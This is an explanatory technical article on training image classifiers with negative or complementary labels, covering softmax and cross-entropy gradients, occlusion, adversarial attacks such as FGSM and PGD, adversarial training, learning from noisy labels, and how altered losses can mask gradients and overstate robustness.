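# Training image classifiers on what a class is not: negative labels, occlusion and adversarial examples

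## Classifiers, hidden objects, adversarial examples and the idea of a negative label

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. Developers usually train it on pictures that are each labelled with the class they show. A negative label, or complementary label, names a class the picture does not belong to ("this is not an 8"). Some methods train on negative labels directly. Others penalise whatever inside the network supports any class except the true one. Much of this work aims to improve performance on partly hidden objects and adversarial examples, both of which ordinary classifiers handle badly. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually slightly, so that the classifier gets it wrong.

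### From pixels to probabilities

Most current image classifiers are neural networks, which are built from neurons. *A decade of adversarial examples* (Trusov, Limonova and Arlazarov, 2025) describes a neuron as a small function that multiplies each input by a weight, sums the results, adds a constant and passes the total through a non-linear function. A layer is a set of neurons with the same inputs, and a network is a chain of layers. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training images. Backpropagation works from the last layer to the first to compute the gradient, which is how fast the loss changes with each weight. Gradient descent then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

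Milošević and Racković (2019), in *Classification Based on Missing Features in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, used a small network. Its input is a greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels from MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 handwritten digits. The first layer slides 20 small filters over the image, and each filter responds wherever its pattern occurs. A second layer applies 50 filters to the output of the first. The result is a list of 800 numbers, called the feature vector, which records which patterns occur in the image and where. This vector passes through a layer of 500 neurons, and a final layer produces ten raw scores, called logits, one per digit.

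Logits can be any size and can be negative, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. If zⱼ is the logit of class j, its probability is

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

*Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, has an example with three classes. An image gets logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. The exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, which sum to about 13.1, so the probabilities are 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. If the image shows a chicken, the margin, which is the true class's logit minus the highest wrong logit, is 2.2 − 1.0 = 1.2. The classifier is right whenever the margin is positive. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so lowering both wrong logits by 1 has the same effect as raising the chicken's logit by 1.

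The standard training loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the true class. For the chicken, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the picture had shown a dog, the loss would have been about 2.3.

### What ordinary training already does to the wrong classes

Cross-entropy looks as if it concerns the true class alone. Its gradient shows otherwise. Writing t for the true class and substituting the softmax formula, the loss becomes

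L = log Σₖ exp(zₖ) − zₜ

The derivative of the first term with respect to zⱼ is just pⱼ. The second term contributes −1 for the true class and nothing for the others. So if y is the vector with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, the gradient with respect to the logits is p − y. (*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) reaches the same result by the longer route, differentiating the softmax first.)

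For the chicken, p − y is (0.21, −0.31, 0.10). Gradient descent moves against this gradient, so the chicken's logit rises in proportion to 0.31, while those for cat and dog fall in proportion to 0.21 and 0.10. A step of size 1 applied directly to the logits would change them to 0.79, 2.51 and 0.20 and the probabilities to 0.14, 0.78 and 0.08, and the margin would grow from 1.2 to about 1.7. Real training changes the weights, so the logits follow this step only roughly, but they move in the same direction. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which the wrong classes with the most probability get the strongest push away.

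An ordinary label therefore already acts like a complete set of negative labels, weighted by the network's current mistakes. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) claim in *Complement Objective Training* that cross-entropy "largely ignores" information from the wrong classes, because the formula contains only the true class's probability, though they grant that the other probabilities fall indirectly. "Ignores" seems too strong given p − y, but they have a point about the value of the loss. With the chicken at 0.69, the margin is about 1.5 if the remaining 0.31 is split evenly between cat and dog, and about 0.8 if it all goes to the cat. The loss is 0.37 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish a classifier with one strong rival class from a classifier with two weak ones.

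The push also fades. Once the true class has a probability of 0.99, the wrong classes share a total push of 0.01.

On a fully labelled dataset, an explicit negative signal adds no information, since "chicken" already implies "not cat" and "not dog". Any gain would have to come from dividing probability differently among the wrong classes, continuing to update the network after the cross-entropy gradient has become small, applying a penalty deeper in the network, or using extra images and labels that ordinary training can't use.

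### Hidden objects

An object is occluded when another object, a mask or a cut in the image hides part of it. In *OASIC*, Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026) distinguish two ways occlusion reduces accuracy: it removes information, and it adds patterns that distract the network. They covered photographs of 196 car models with foliage, smoke, rubble or plain grey, and tested a network that had seen no occlusion in training. Foliage and rubble reduced accuracy more than grey did. Maps of which pixels drove the output showed that this was because the network often relied on the foliage or rubble, whereas under grey patches it still relied on the visible parts of the car.

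Negative training might reduce distraction by suppressing false evidence for wrong classes, but no loss function can recover missing pixels.

Gijzen and colleagues define severity as the fraction of the image affected. This measure is convenient but a poor guide on its own, because covering the same fraction can reduce accuracy by very different amounts. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) compares solid and scattered occluders on a CLIP-type model, a network that learns from images paired with text. At around 80% occlusion, bars across the image reduced accuracy by 21.6 percentage points, and simulated rain reduced it by 60.2. The network evidently classified vehicles better when one large piece was visible than when only specks from across the vehicle were.

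Milošević and Racković tested a simple kind of occlusion on images of digits. They removed the top half, the left half, two diagonal quarters or three small squares from each test image and left the training images whole. These cuts remove information but add little texture, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a classifier can recognize a road sign behind leaves.

### Adversarial examples and the attacks that make them

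An adversarial example can look identical to the original image to a person. Researchers define how close the two images must be by setting a perturbation limit ε (epsilon), usually the most that any single pixel value may change. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255, or eight steps on the 255-step brightness scale. On MNIST it is often 0.3 of the full range, which is easily visible but leaves the digit readable. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than half the full range can turn any image uniformly grey, so no classifier can withstand such an attack.

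Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue that such small changes work because their effects add up over many pixels. If a score is a weighted sum of pixels, moving each pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the score increases it by ε times the average size of a weight times the number of pixels. With 784 pixels, ε = 0.1 and weights averaging 0.1 in size, the score rises by 7.84, far more than enough to overcome a margin of 1.2. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for this to apply.

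Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), follows directly. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels instead of the weights, and takes one step uphill:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its true label and θ the network's weights. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a simple softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the resulting images.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α:

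xₙ₊₁ = Π( xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₙ, y)) )

The symbol Π stands for projection. After each step, it moves any pixel that differs from the original by more than ε back to that limit. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point within the limit and sometimes restart several times.

Both attacks usually use the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, so they also depend on the vector p − y. By the chain rule, the pixel gradient is the sum over classes of (pⱼ − yⱼ) times the pixel gradient of zⱼ. If a network's probabilities are so close to y that this gradient rounds to zero, the attack can't tell which way to change the pixels, even if an adversarial example exists well within its perturbation limit. This is one form of gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to an attack without removing the adversarial examples.

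FGSM and PGD are normally white-box attacks, meaning that the attacker has full knowledge of the system. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, also counts adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence being tested, as white-box. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system. Some black-box attacks query the model and use its scores, or only its final answers. Transfer attacks build adversarial examples on a substitute model and then use them against the target. NIST notes that researchers have repeatedly published defences after testing them against weak attackers, and that stronger attacks then broke those defences.

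### Adversarial training

The most thoroughly tested defence is adversarial training: generating adversarial examples afresh as the model learns, and training on them with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the change δ that raises the loss most while altering no pixel by more than ε. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the resulting images, with the loss averaged (E) over the training data. The survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives essentially the same formula as the common basis of recent methods. In practice PGD solves the inner problem only approximately, and the strength of the attack matters a good deal. When Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at a large ε, the network overfitted to the one-step examples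 and had no robustness to PGD.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation limit. Their CIFAR-10 model, trained on seven-step PGD at ε = 8/255, shows how much this figure depends on the test.

| Attack on the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues | Attacker's access | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 87.3% |
| FGSM | White-box | 56.1% |
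| PGD, 7 steps | White-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | White-box | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, made on a separately trained copy | Black-box (transfer) | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, made on an ordinarily trained copy | Black-box (transfer) | 86.0% |

Running only the last test would have made the classifier look nearly invulnerable. Many experiments with negative signals stop at FGSM or transfer attacks, so their results are weaker evidence of robustness.

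Adversarially trained models have become much more robust since 2017, but they are still less accurate than ordinary networks on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled the adversarially trained models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks. The most robust of 98 CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255 has 75.28% accuracy under attack and 93.6% on clean images. On average, the models' clean accuracy is about 7.6 points lower than that of ordinary networks of the same or similar design. Any claim that a negative-label method improves robustness should be compared with figures like these.

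### Four meanings of "negative"

The literature uses "negative" for at least four different things. The digit 5, which has no closed loop, can illustrate each.

- A label naming a wrong class: the picture of a 5 comes with the note "not an 8", which rules out one digit and leaves nine.
- A penalty on wrong-class outputs or activations: the picture has its true label, 5, and the loss adds a charge for probability on 8, or for activity in loop-like features that raise the logit of 8.
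- A feature that is absent: the image contains no closed loop, and that absence is itself evidence for 5 over 0, 6, 8 and 9.
- An image that belongs to no class: a smudge with a loop in it is not a digit at all, and the network should learn not to call it an 8.

A label that names a wrong class is most useful when nobody knows the true class. The penalty needs no new data and changes only which of the possible classifiers training tends to produce.

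The absent-feature idea comes from Milošević and Racković, who pair the missing loop with a missing sharp corner. In their scheme, the loop occurs in 0, 6, 8 and 9 and the corner in 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, so a digit with neither must be a 5. They offer this only as an illustration (plenty of handwritten 5s have corners), and their missing-feature networks invert the whole feature vector without naming any feature. An ordinary network can do something similar. If the loop feature has a negative weight towards 5, an image without a loop scores higher for 5 than the same image with one. Occlusion complicates this reasoning because a feature can be hidden and still belong to the object, like the loop of a 9 whose top half is covered.

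A softmax classifier for the ten digits must divide a total probability of one among them, even when an image shows no digit. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random noise to such a classifier. For 98.35% of them, it gave some digit a probability above one half, with an average confidence of 92.8% on those mistakes. They note that the traditional remedy is to add an output class for such "rubbish" inputs, also known as a none-of-these, null or background class.

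## Losses that train on "this image is not class k"

Complementary-label learning trains a classifier to pick the right class for new images using only negative labels, with one or more per training image. *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (2026) separates the case of one negative label per image from the case of several, up to one fewer than the number of classes. At that maximum, the labels are equivalent to a true label because they rule out every class but one.

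### Where negative labels come from

Negative labels are attractive mainly because they are cheaper to collect. Choosing the right class from a long list can take expertise, while almost anyone can point to a wrong one. *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple way to collect them. The system picks a class at random and asks a worker whether the image belongs to it. If the worker says no, that class becomes the negative label, and if the worker says yes, it becomes the true label. Because the choice is random, every wrong class is equally likely to become the negative label. The paper also suggests using negative labels in surveys with very private questions, where software would save a random wrong answer in place of the respondent's true one.

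Researchers whose images are already labeled don't need workers to supply negative labels. They can draw a class at random from all those other than the given label, and most experiments in this field do this with standard datasets.

A single negative label carries little information. If ten classes are equally likely, a true label provides log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and a negative label provides log₂(10/9), or about 0.15 bits, about 22 times less. With 100 classes, the figures are 6.6 and 0.0145 bits, and the ratio is about 460. Even if a negative label takes a worker little effort, collecting the same information with negative labels can therefore take more work, unless the network can combine them across many similar images.

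### Recovering the ordinary loss

The first method for doing this, from 2017, estimated the loss the classifier would have had with true labels. It worked only with certain loss functions, not including cross-entropy. Ishida and colleagues extended it to any loss.

Let ℓ(j) be the loss the network would incur on an image if class j were the true one. With K classes and negative label k, the estimator is

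ℓ̄(k) = −(K − 1) · ℓ(k) + Σⱼ ℓ(j)

The estimator relies on the uniform assumption, that each of the K − 1 wrong classes has probability 1/(K − 1) of being the negative label. Averaging ℓ̄ over those classes turns the first term into minus the sum of their losses. This cancels everything in the second term except the loss of the true class, so the estimator is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the ordinary loss.

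The estimate is right on average but can be far off for a single image. Suppose a three-class network gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first class is the true one. The cross-entropy losses for the three classes are 0.51, 1.20 and 2.30, which sum to 4.02. If the negative label names the second class, the estimate is 4.02 − 2 × 1.20 ≈ 1.61. If it names the third, the estimate is 4.02 − 2 × 2.30 ≈ −0.59. The two estimates average 0.51, the loss for the true class, but the second is negative, which a cross-entropy loss cannot be.

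Each image usually has only one fixed negative label, so there is no averaging over labels for that image. The network can keep lowering the estimate by pushing the named class's probability towards zero, because ℓ(k) then grows without limit and the estimate subtracts it. When Ishida and colleagues trained a linear model on MNIST, the estimated loss fell below zero around the hundredth pass through the data. Test accuracy peaked at about the same point and then declined. A network with a hidden layer deteriorated faster. They proposed two corrections, one that stops parts of the estimate from going negative and one that reverses the training step when they do.

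Chou, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Unbiased Risk Estimators Can Mislead*, traced the failure to the fixed label. When they redrew the negative label on every pass, the estimated loss fluctuated but did not stay negative. Redrawing requires knowing the true label, so that it can be excluded. They also compared the gradient from one negative label with the gradient the true label would give. For a deep network on CIFAR-10, the mean squared error between the two was about 250 times larger with the unbiased estimator than with the loss −log(1 − pₖ). That loss has a small bias, but its gradients vary far less between draws. The network reached 53.9% test accuracy with it, compared with 29.1% with the unbiased estimator and 41.1% with the better of that estimator's two corrected versions.

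### The loss −log(1 − pₖ)

Kim, Yim and colleagues (2019), in *NLNL*, introduced this loss under the name negative learning. If the label says "not class k", then

L = −log(1 − pₖ)

The loss is zero when the network gives class k no probability and grows without limit as pₖ approaches one. Under the uniform assumption, a random draw would name class k with probability (1 − pₖ)/(K − 1) if the network's probabilities were correct. Minimising the loss therefore maximises the likelihood of the labels actually drawn.

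To find the gradient with respect to the logits, start from the derivative of softmax: pₖ changes with its own logit at the rate pₖ(1 − pₖ), and with any other logit zⱼ at the rate −pₖpⱼ. The derivative of −log(1 − pₖ) with respect to pₖ is 1/(1 − pₖ). Multiplying gives

∂L/∂zₖ = pₖ

∂L/∂zⱼ = −pₖ · pⱼ / (1 − pₖ) for every other class j

With the same probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and a label that rules out the second class, the gradient with respect to the logits is (−0.26, 0.30, −0.04). Gradient descent lowers the second logit and raises the other two, but it raises the first six times as much as the third because the first class has six times the probability. After a step of size 1 on the logits, the probabilities are about 0.70, 0.20 and 0.09. The first class gains all the probability that the second loses, plus a little from the third.

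With an ordinary label, the gradient is p − y. With a negative label, it is p − q, where q is the network's prediction after setting the named class to zero and rescaling the rest to sum to one. Here q is (0.86, 0, 0.14). Only the zero in q comes from the label, so a negative label mostly reinforces the class the network already ranks highest, unless that is the class the label names.

If the true class in this example is the third, the label "not the second" is correct, but the step still widens the first class's lead. Only the label "not the first" reduces that lead. Averaged over both possible labels, the first logit falls by 0.17, the second rises by 0.08 and the third rises by 0.10. Training on the true label would have raised the third logit by 0.9. Negative labels therefore move the network towards the right answer on average, but slowly, and individual steps often move it in other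 directions. This loss also does not flatten the remaining probabilities, as methods based on complement entropy aim to do. Complement entropy is the entropy of the wrong classes' probabilities after rescaling them to sum to one.

Training on negative labels becomes even slower as the number of classes grows. An untrained network gives each of K classes a probability of about 1/K, so a correct negative label pushes up the true class's logit in proportion to 1/(K(K − 1)). This is 1/90 for ten classes and 1/9,900 for a hundred, which is 110 times smaller. Kim and colleagues found that their method did not converge on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, in the number of passes through the data that had been enough for the ten-class CIFAR-10. They solved this by drawing 110 negative labels for each image at every step, with repeats allowed. This added little computing time because all 110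 losses share one pass of the image through the network. The solution requires each image to have a label already, so that negative labels can be drawn from the other classes, because annotators are unlikely to supply 110 negative labels per image.

Later in training, the push becomes small for another reason. Most random negative labels name classes to which a half-trained network already gives a low probability. If that probability is 0.001, no logit receives a push larger than 0.001.

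### Learning from mislabelled images

Kim and colleagues designed the loss for datasets in which every image has a label but some labels are wrong. Suppose a picture of a dog carries the label "car". Ordinary training teaches the network that the dog is a car. Their method draws a random class other than "car", such as "bird", and teaches the network that the picture is not a bird, which is true. If 40% of the labels in a ten-class dataset are wrong, only 0.4/9, or 4.4%, of the negative labels rule out the true class.

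This can't be the whole explanation, because the method draws a new negative label at every step. Over a long run it rules out every class except "car", including dog, so the full labelling mistake still reaches the network. The sizes of the pushes probably matter more. Suppose the network gives the dog picture a probability of 0.95 for dog and 0.02 for car. Cross-entropy pushes the car logit up by 0.98. The negative loss pushes it up substantially only when the label drawn is "dog", which happens one time in nine, and the average push is about 0.04. Now take a correctly labelled image with a less confident prediction, 0.3 for the labelled class and 0.7 for one other class. Cross-entropy pushes the labelled class up by 0.7 and the negative loss by about 0.08 on average. The mislabelled image therefore gets the larger push under cross-entropy but the smaller one under the negative loss.

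The measured behaviour fits this account. With about 30% label noise on CIFAR-10, ordinary training eventually made the network confident in the wrong labels as well as the right ones, and test accuracy fell. Under negative learning, confidence in the wrong labels stayed much lower. Kim and colleagues used that gap to sort the data in three stages of 720 passes each:

1. Train on all images with the negative loss.
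2. Continue with the negative loss, but only on images whose given label has a probability above 1/K.
3. Switch to ordinary cross-entropy on images whose given label has a probability above 0.5.

The method treats the images left out of the third stage as mislabelled and discards their labels. A new network then trains on the remaining images and relabels the others, and a final network trains on all the images. When 45% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, the method flagged 45.15% of the images as mislabelled. It caught 95.8% of the mislabelled images, and 95.4% of the images it flagged were mislabelled.

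The table gives test accuracy when the wrong labels were spread evenly over the other classes.

| Wrong labels | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, NLNL | CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | CIFAR-100, NLNL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 87.0% | 94.2% | 58.7% | 71.5% |
| 40% | 81.9% | 92.4% | 48.2% | 66.4% |
| 60% | 74.1% | 88.3% | 37.4% | 56.5% |
| 80% | 53.8% | Did not converge | 18.1% | Did not converge |

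These are large gains, and at 20% to 60% noise NLNL also beat the other noise-tolerant methods in the comparison. The negative loss accounts for only part of the improvement. In separate runs with 45% wrong labels, the complete procedure reached 91.2%. Dropping the two selective stages but keeping the first stage and the relabelling reduced this to 72.5%. Much of the benefit comes from choosing which images to trust, and the last selective stage is ordinary positive training.

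NLNL also did worse when the labelling mistakes followed a pattern. On CIFAR-100, Kim and colleagues changed some labels to a neighbouring class within the same broad group, as a careless annotator might. With 30% of labels changed, NLNL scored 54.9%, while a competing loss that needed no extra information scored 61.9%. Kim and colleagues reasonably dismiss 80% noise as unrealistic, but people do mislabel images as similar classes.

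Later methods for noisy labels still use negative learning. *Joint Negative and Positive Learning for Noisy Labels* (2021) merges the three stages into one, which speeds up training and improves filtering. *Active Negative Loss* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2024) flips standard losses upside down to penalize the classes an image's label does not name, rescales these penalties to reduce the influence of label noise, and combines them with ordinary losses. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) applies the negative loss only to images it has flagged as probably belonging to none of the classes. This seems a good fit, because every negative label is true for such an image.

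### What happens when people supply the labels

Almost all the early results used computer-generated negative labels that were error-free and evenly spread. In *CLImage*, Wang, Mai and colleagues (2023) tested labels that lacked these guarantees. They showed crowdsourcing workers an image and four randomly chosen classes, and asked them to pick any one that was wrong. Three workers labelled each image, and the main experiments used the first answer.

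On CIFAR-10, the workers mistakenly named the true class 3.93% of the time. Error rates on three other datasets ranged from 2.80% to 5.19%. The workers also chose "airplane" and "automobile" unusually often overall, though they tended to choose animals for pictures of vehicles. *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* (2026) reports a resulting class imbalance ratio of about 1.56, which is fairly low.

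Wang and colleagues then trained the same network on three kinds of label. The 20-class data in the table use the broad groups of CIFAR-100 as classes. Both rows with negative labels use the loss −log(1 − pₖ).

| Training labels | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 in 20 groups |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 82.8% | 63.8% |
| One random, error-free negative label per image | 63.8% | 21.4% |
| One negative label per image from a worker | 34.8% | 8.0% |
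| Guessing at random | 10% | 5% |

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 29 percentage points with the workers' labels, although fewer than 4% of them were wrong. Wang and colleagues removed the possible causes one at a time and found that the wrong labels accounted for most of the drop. As they deleted more of these, accuracy approached the level reached with random, error-free labels. The workers' preference for certain labels had a negligible effect on accuracy, though it made networks more prone to overfitting.

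Simple arithmetic suggests that so few errors do so much damage because negative labels distinguish the true class less clearly than true labels do. With true labels and a 4% error rate, annotators name the true class 96% of the time and each wrong class about 0.4% of the time. With negative labels, the network has to learn which class annotators name least often. At an error rate of 3.93%, they name the true class 3.93% of the time and each wrong class about 10.7% of the time on average. In the 20-class data, the figures are 2.8% and 5.1%, which are hard to tell apart from one label per image. A method built to tolerate mistaken negative labels did even worse on CIFAR-10, at 20.2%.

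Wang and colleagues originally planned to use 100 classes, but gave that up when preliminary tests showed that the leading methods could not produce a meaningful classifier even from randomly chosen negative labels with no errors. They also found that published accuracies may be too high, because researchers usually use true labels to choose settings such as the learning rate. Choosing these settings with negative labels alone lowered accuracy by up to nearly 5 points.

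Newer methods get much more out of each label by sharing information between images. Li, Li and Jia (2025), in *Complementary Label Learning with Positive Label Guessing and Negative Label Enhancement*, show the network a lightly altered and a heavily altered version of every image. For each version, they check whether the network's top choice has been stable over recent training passes, is confident enough and is not the class ruled out by the negative label. If both versions meet these conditions, the method adopts the top choice as the true label. Otherwise it finds the images with the most similar predictions and borrows their most common negative labels, because these neighbours probably belong to the same class but carry different negative labels. For example, if most of an image's neighbours are labelled "not a truck" or "not a frog", the image is probably neither.

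With one generated negative label per image, this method reached 94.78% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 79.87% for a plain logarithmic loss. On STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes, it raised the best previous result from 34.96% to 55.25%. By the end of training on CIFAR-10, it had filled in nearly all nine negative labels for each image. On CIFAR-100, it needed several negative labels per image from the start, and its best result was 64.33%.

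*Intra-Cluster Mixup* (2025) also shares negative labels between similar images, and identifies a risk that careless sharing can make those labels wrong. Mixup blends two training images and their labels. If it blends a cat labelled "not a dog" with a dog labelled "not a cat", each negative label is wrong for half of the mixture.

Classifiers trained on negative labels can now perform nearly as well as those trained on true labels when there are ten classes and the negative labels are correct and chosen at random. The training methods achieve this by reconstructing the true labels.

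### Wrong labels and altered images are different problems

Researchers use the word "robust" both for methods that tolerate wrong training labels and for classifiers that withstand adversarial examples. The first kind of robustness does not imply the second, because label noise changes only the training labels, while an adversarial attack changes the input images after training.

At best, a noise-tolerant method normally produces the classifier that correct labels would have given. The unbiased estimator is a clear case, since its average is the ordinary loss. But Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM to fool classifiers trained on correct labels, so removing every effect of label noise would still produce the kind of model they fooled.

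The loss −log(1 − pₖ) does not change this, because it depends only on the network's output for the unaltered training image. Unlike adversarial training, it involves no search over nearby images, and it does not limit how quickly the logits change with the pixels. Two networks can give the same probabilities, and so have the same loss, on every training image, even if an attacker can fool one with a far smaller change than the other requires. Researchers have combined negative labels with adversarial training, but the search over altered images then comes from the adversarial training.

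Mistakes in random negative labels are spread over thousands of images and partly cancel out, whereas an attacker chooses the change to each pixel of a single image so that the effects add up.

Kim and colleagues tested NLNL only on images without attacks or occlusion, and the main results of Li and colleagues are also for accuracy on unaltered test images. Both sets of results are good evidence about learning from poor labels, but they don't show whether lowering the scores of wrong classes helps against adversarial attacks or occlusion.

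## How a changed loss can fool an attack without making the classifier robust

Gradient masking can raise a classifier's measured robust accuracy without making the classifier robust. Methods that alter the loss or the logits are especially prone to this masking, because FGSM and PGD usually compute their steps from the gradient of a loss on those logits.

*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) explains that measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. A single adversarial example proves that the classifier fails near an image, but when a search finds none, a better search might still find one.

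Masking is common. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on it. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. The causes of masking in these defences were fairly visible, such as steps with no derivative, random changes to the input or very long chains of computation. Masking caused by a changed loss is harder to spot, because the network has its usual layers and every gradient exists.

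### When the true class's probability is close to one

With the true class t separated from the wrong classes, the pixel gradient of cross-entropy is

∇ₓL = −(1 − pₜ) ∇ₓzₜ + Σ pᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ

where the sum covers the wrong classes. An attack that follows this gradient lowers the true logit through the first term and raises the wrong logits through the second. As pₜ approaches one, every coefficient approaches zero. FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each entry, so a tiny gradient serves them as well as a large one until the computer rounds it to zero.

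Multiplying all the logits by a large constant can fool a gradient-based attack without making the classifier robust. The picture of a chicken has logits of 2.2 for chicken, 1.0 for cat and 0.3 for dog. Multiplying them by 100 reduces the cat's probability to about e⁻¹²⁰, or 10⁻⁵². The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero, and the whole gradient vanishes. The margin between chicken and cat grows from 1.2 to 120, but any change to the pixels also moves the logits 100 times as far. The classifier makes the same decision as before on every image, so it has the same adversarial examples.

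Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and PGD had little effect. Dividing the logits by a constant doesn't change the classifier's decisions, but doing so before the attack made PGD far more effective. With cross-entropy loss, even an improved version of PGD only reduced the original model's accuracy from 81.3% on clean images to 79.7%. Attacks that used other losses reduced it to about 40%.

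A loss that keeps pushing wrong logits down after cross-entropy's gradient would have become small can separate the logits much further, so it can unintentionally cause this kind of masking.

### When the wrong classes are equally probable

An attack can also go astray while its gradient is still large enough to use. The wrong classes' probabilities sum to 1 − pₜ, so that factor comes out of the whole expression:

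∇ₓL = (1 − pₜ) · ( −∇ₓzₜ + Σ wᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ ), with wᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − pₜ)

The weights wᵢ are the wrong classes' probabilities, rescaled to sum to one. The attack therefore lowers the true logit and raises a weighted average of the wrong ones. If one wrong class has nearly all the wrong probability, raising this average is almost the same as raising that class's logit alone. If all K − 1 wrong classes are equally probable, each gets a weight of 1/(K − 1), and the attack moves along the average of K − 1 directions, even though it needs only one wrong logit to overtake the true one. Methods based on complement entropy are designed to make the wrong classes equally probable.

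A small example shows how much the averaging can weaken the attack. An image has two pixels, and the attacker may change each by up to 0.05. The true class has a logit of 2, which these changes don't affect, and two rivals, A and B, each have a logit of 0. The pixel gradient is (22, 20) for A's logit and (−20, −22) for B's. Since A and B are equally probable, the two gradients nearly cancel, and their average is (1, −1).

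An FGSM step on cross-entropy raises the first pixel by 0.05 and lowers the second by 0.05. This raises A's logit by 22 × 0.05 − 20 × 0.05 = 0.1 and B's by the same amount, so the true class still leads by 1.9. An attack that targets A follows the gradient of A's logit, (22, 20), and raises both pixels. A's logit rises to 2.1, and the classifier gets the image wrong.

Taking more steps doesn't make the first attack succeed. After the first step, A and B are still tied, the gradient has the same signs, and the projection keeps both pixels where they are. A random starting point usually would make the attack succeed, because the wrong class that starts slightly ahead gets more weight and then moves further ahead. Random starts presumably help less when training has kept the wrong classes nearly equal everywhere around the image.

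A margin attack replaces the average with a single wrong class. It increases the highest wrong logit minus the true one, which Croce and Hein write as −zₜ + max zᵢ. A targeted attack chooses the wrong class in advance, and a multi-targeted attack tries each wrong class in turn and keeps whichever result works.

Margin attacks can fail too. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with one input that may move by up to 2 in either direction. Moving right lowers the true logit steeply, while moving left raises the wrong class's logit more gently. The attack follows the steeper slope to the right, where the classifier is still correct, although it would have succeeded on the left. The paper's remedy, margin decomposition, starts some runs by only raising the highest wrong logit and others by only lowering the true one, then switches all of them to the full margin.

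The tests used networks trained with label smoothing, which lowers the target for the true class and divides the difference equally among the classes. All four networks had the same design, and the attacks used CIFAR-10 images with ε = 8/255.

| Training | FGSM | PGD | Margin decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary with label smoothing | 48.1% | 10.9% | 0.0% |
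| Adversarial | 56.9% | 45.3% | 44.7% |
| Adversarial with label smoothing | 59.1% | 51.2% | 44.5% |

Label smoothing seems to add 11 points to ordinary training and 6 to adversarial training under PGD, but both gains vanish under the better attack. Ma and colleagues attribute the apparent gains to training that makes the wrong logits equal, which shrinks their gradients and lets the true logit dominate the attack's direction. This mechanism differs from cancellation, but equal wrong logits produce both, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

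Accuracy under PGD can greatly overstate a classifier's robustness. Three published defences that combined adversarial training with smoothed or otherwise altered labels scored between 61% and 73% under PGD, but all three scored about 36.5% under a stronger set of attacks, eight points below plain adversarial training.

### Logit pairing and logit squeezing

The best-known case of a changed loss that misled its testers dates from 2018. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed three penalties on a network's logits:

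- Adversarial logit pairing adds the squared distance between the logits of an image and those of its adversarial version.
- Clean logit pairing applies the same penalty to random pairs of unaltered training images, which usually belong to different classes.
- Logit squeezing penalises the size of the logits.

Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing need no adversarial examples during training, so they take much less computation. Kannan and colleagues included clean logit pairing only to measure the effect of the pairing penalty by itself, and its high scores surprised them. They suspected that it worked by keeping the logits small, so they tried squeezing.

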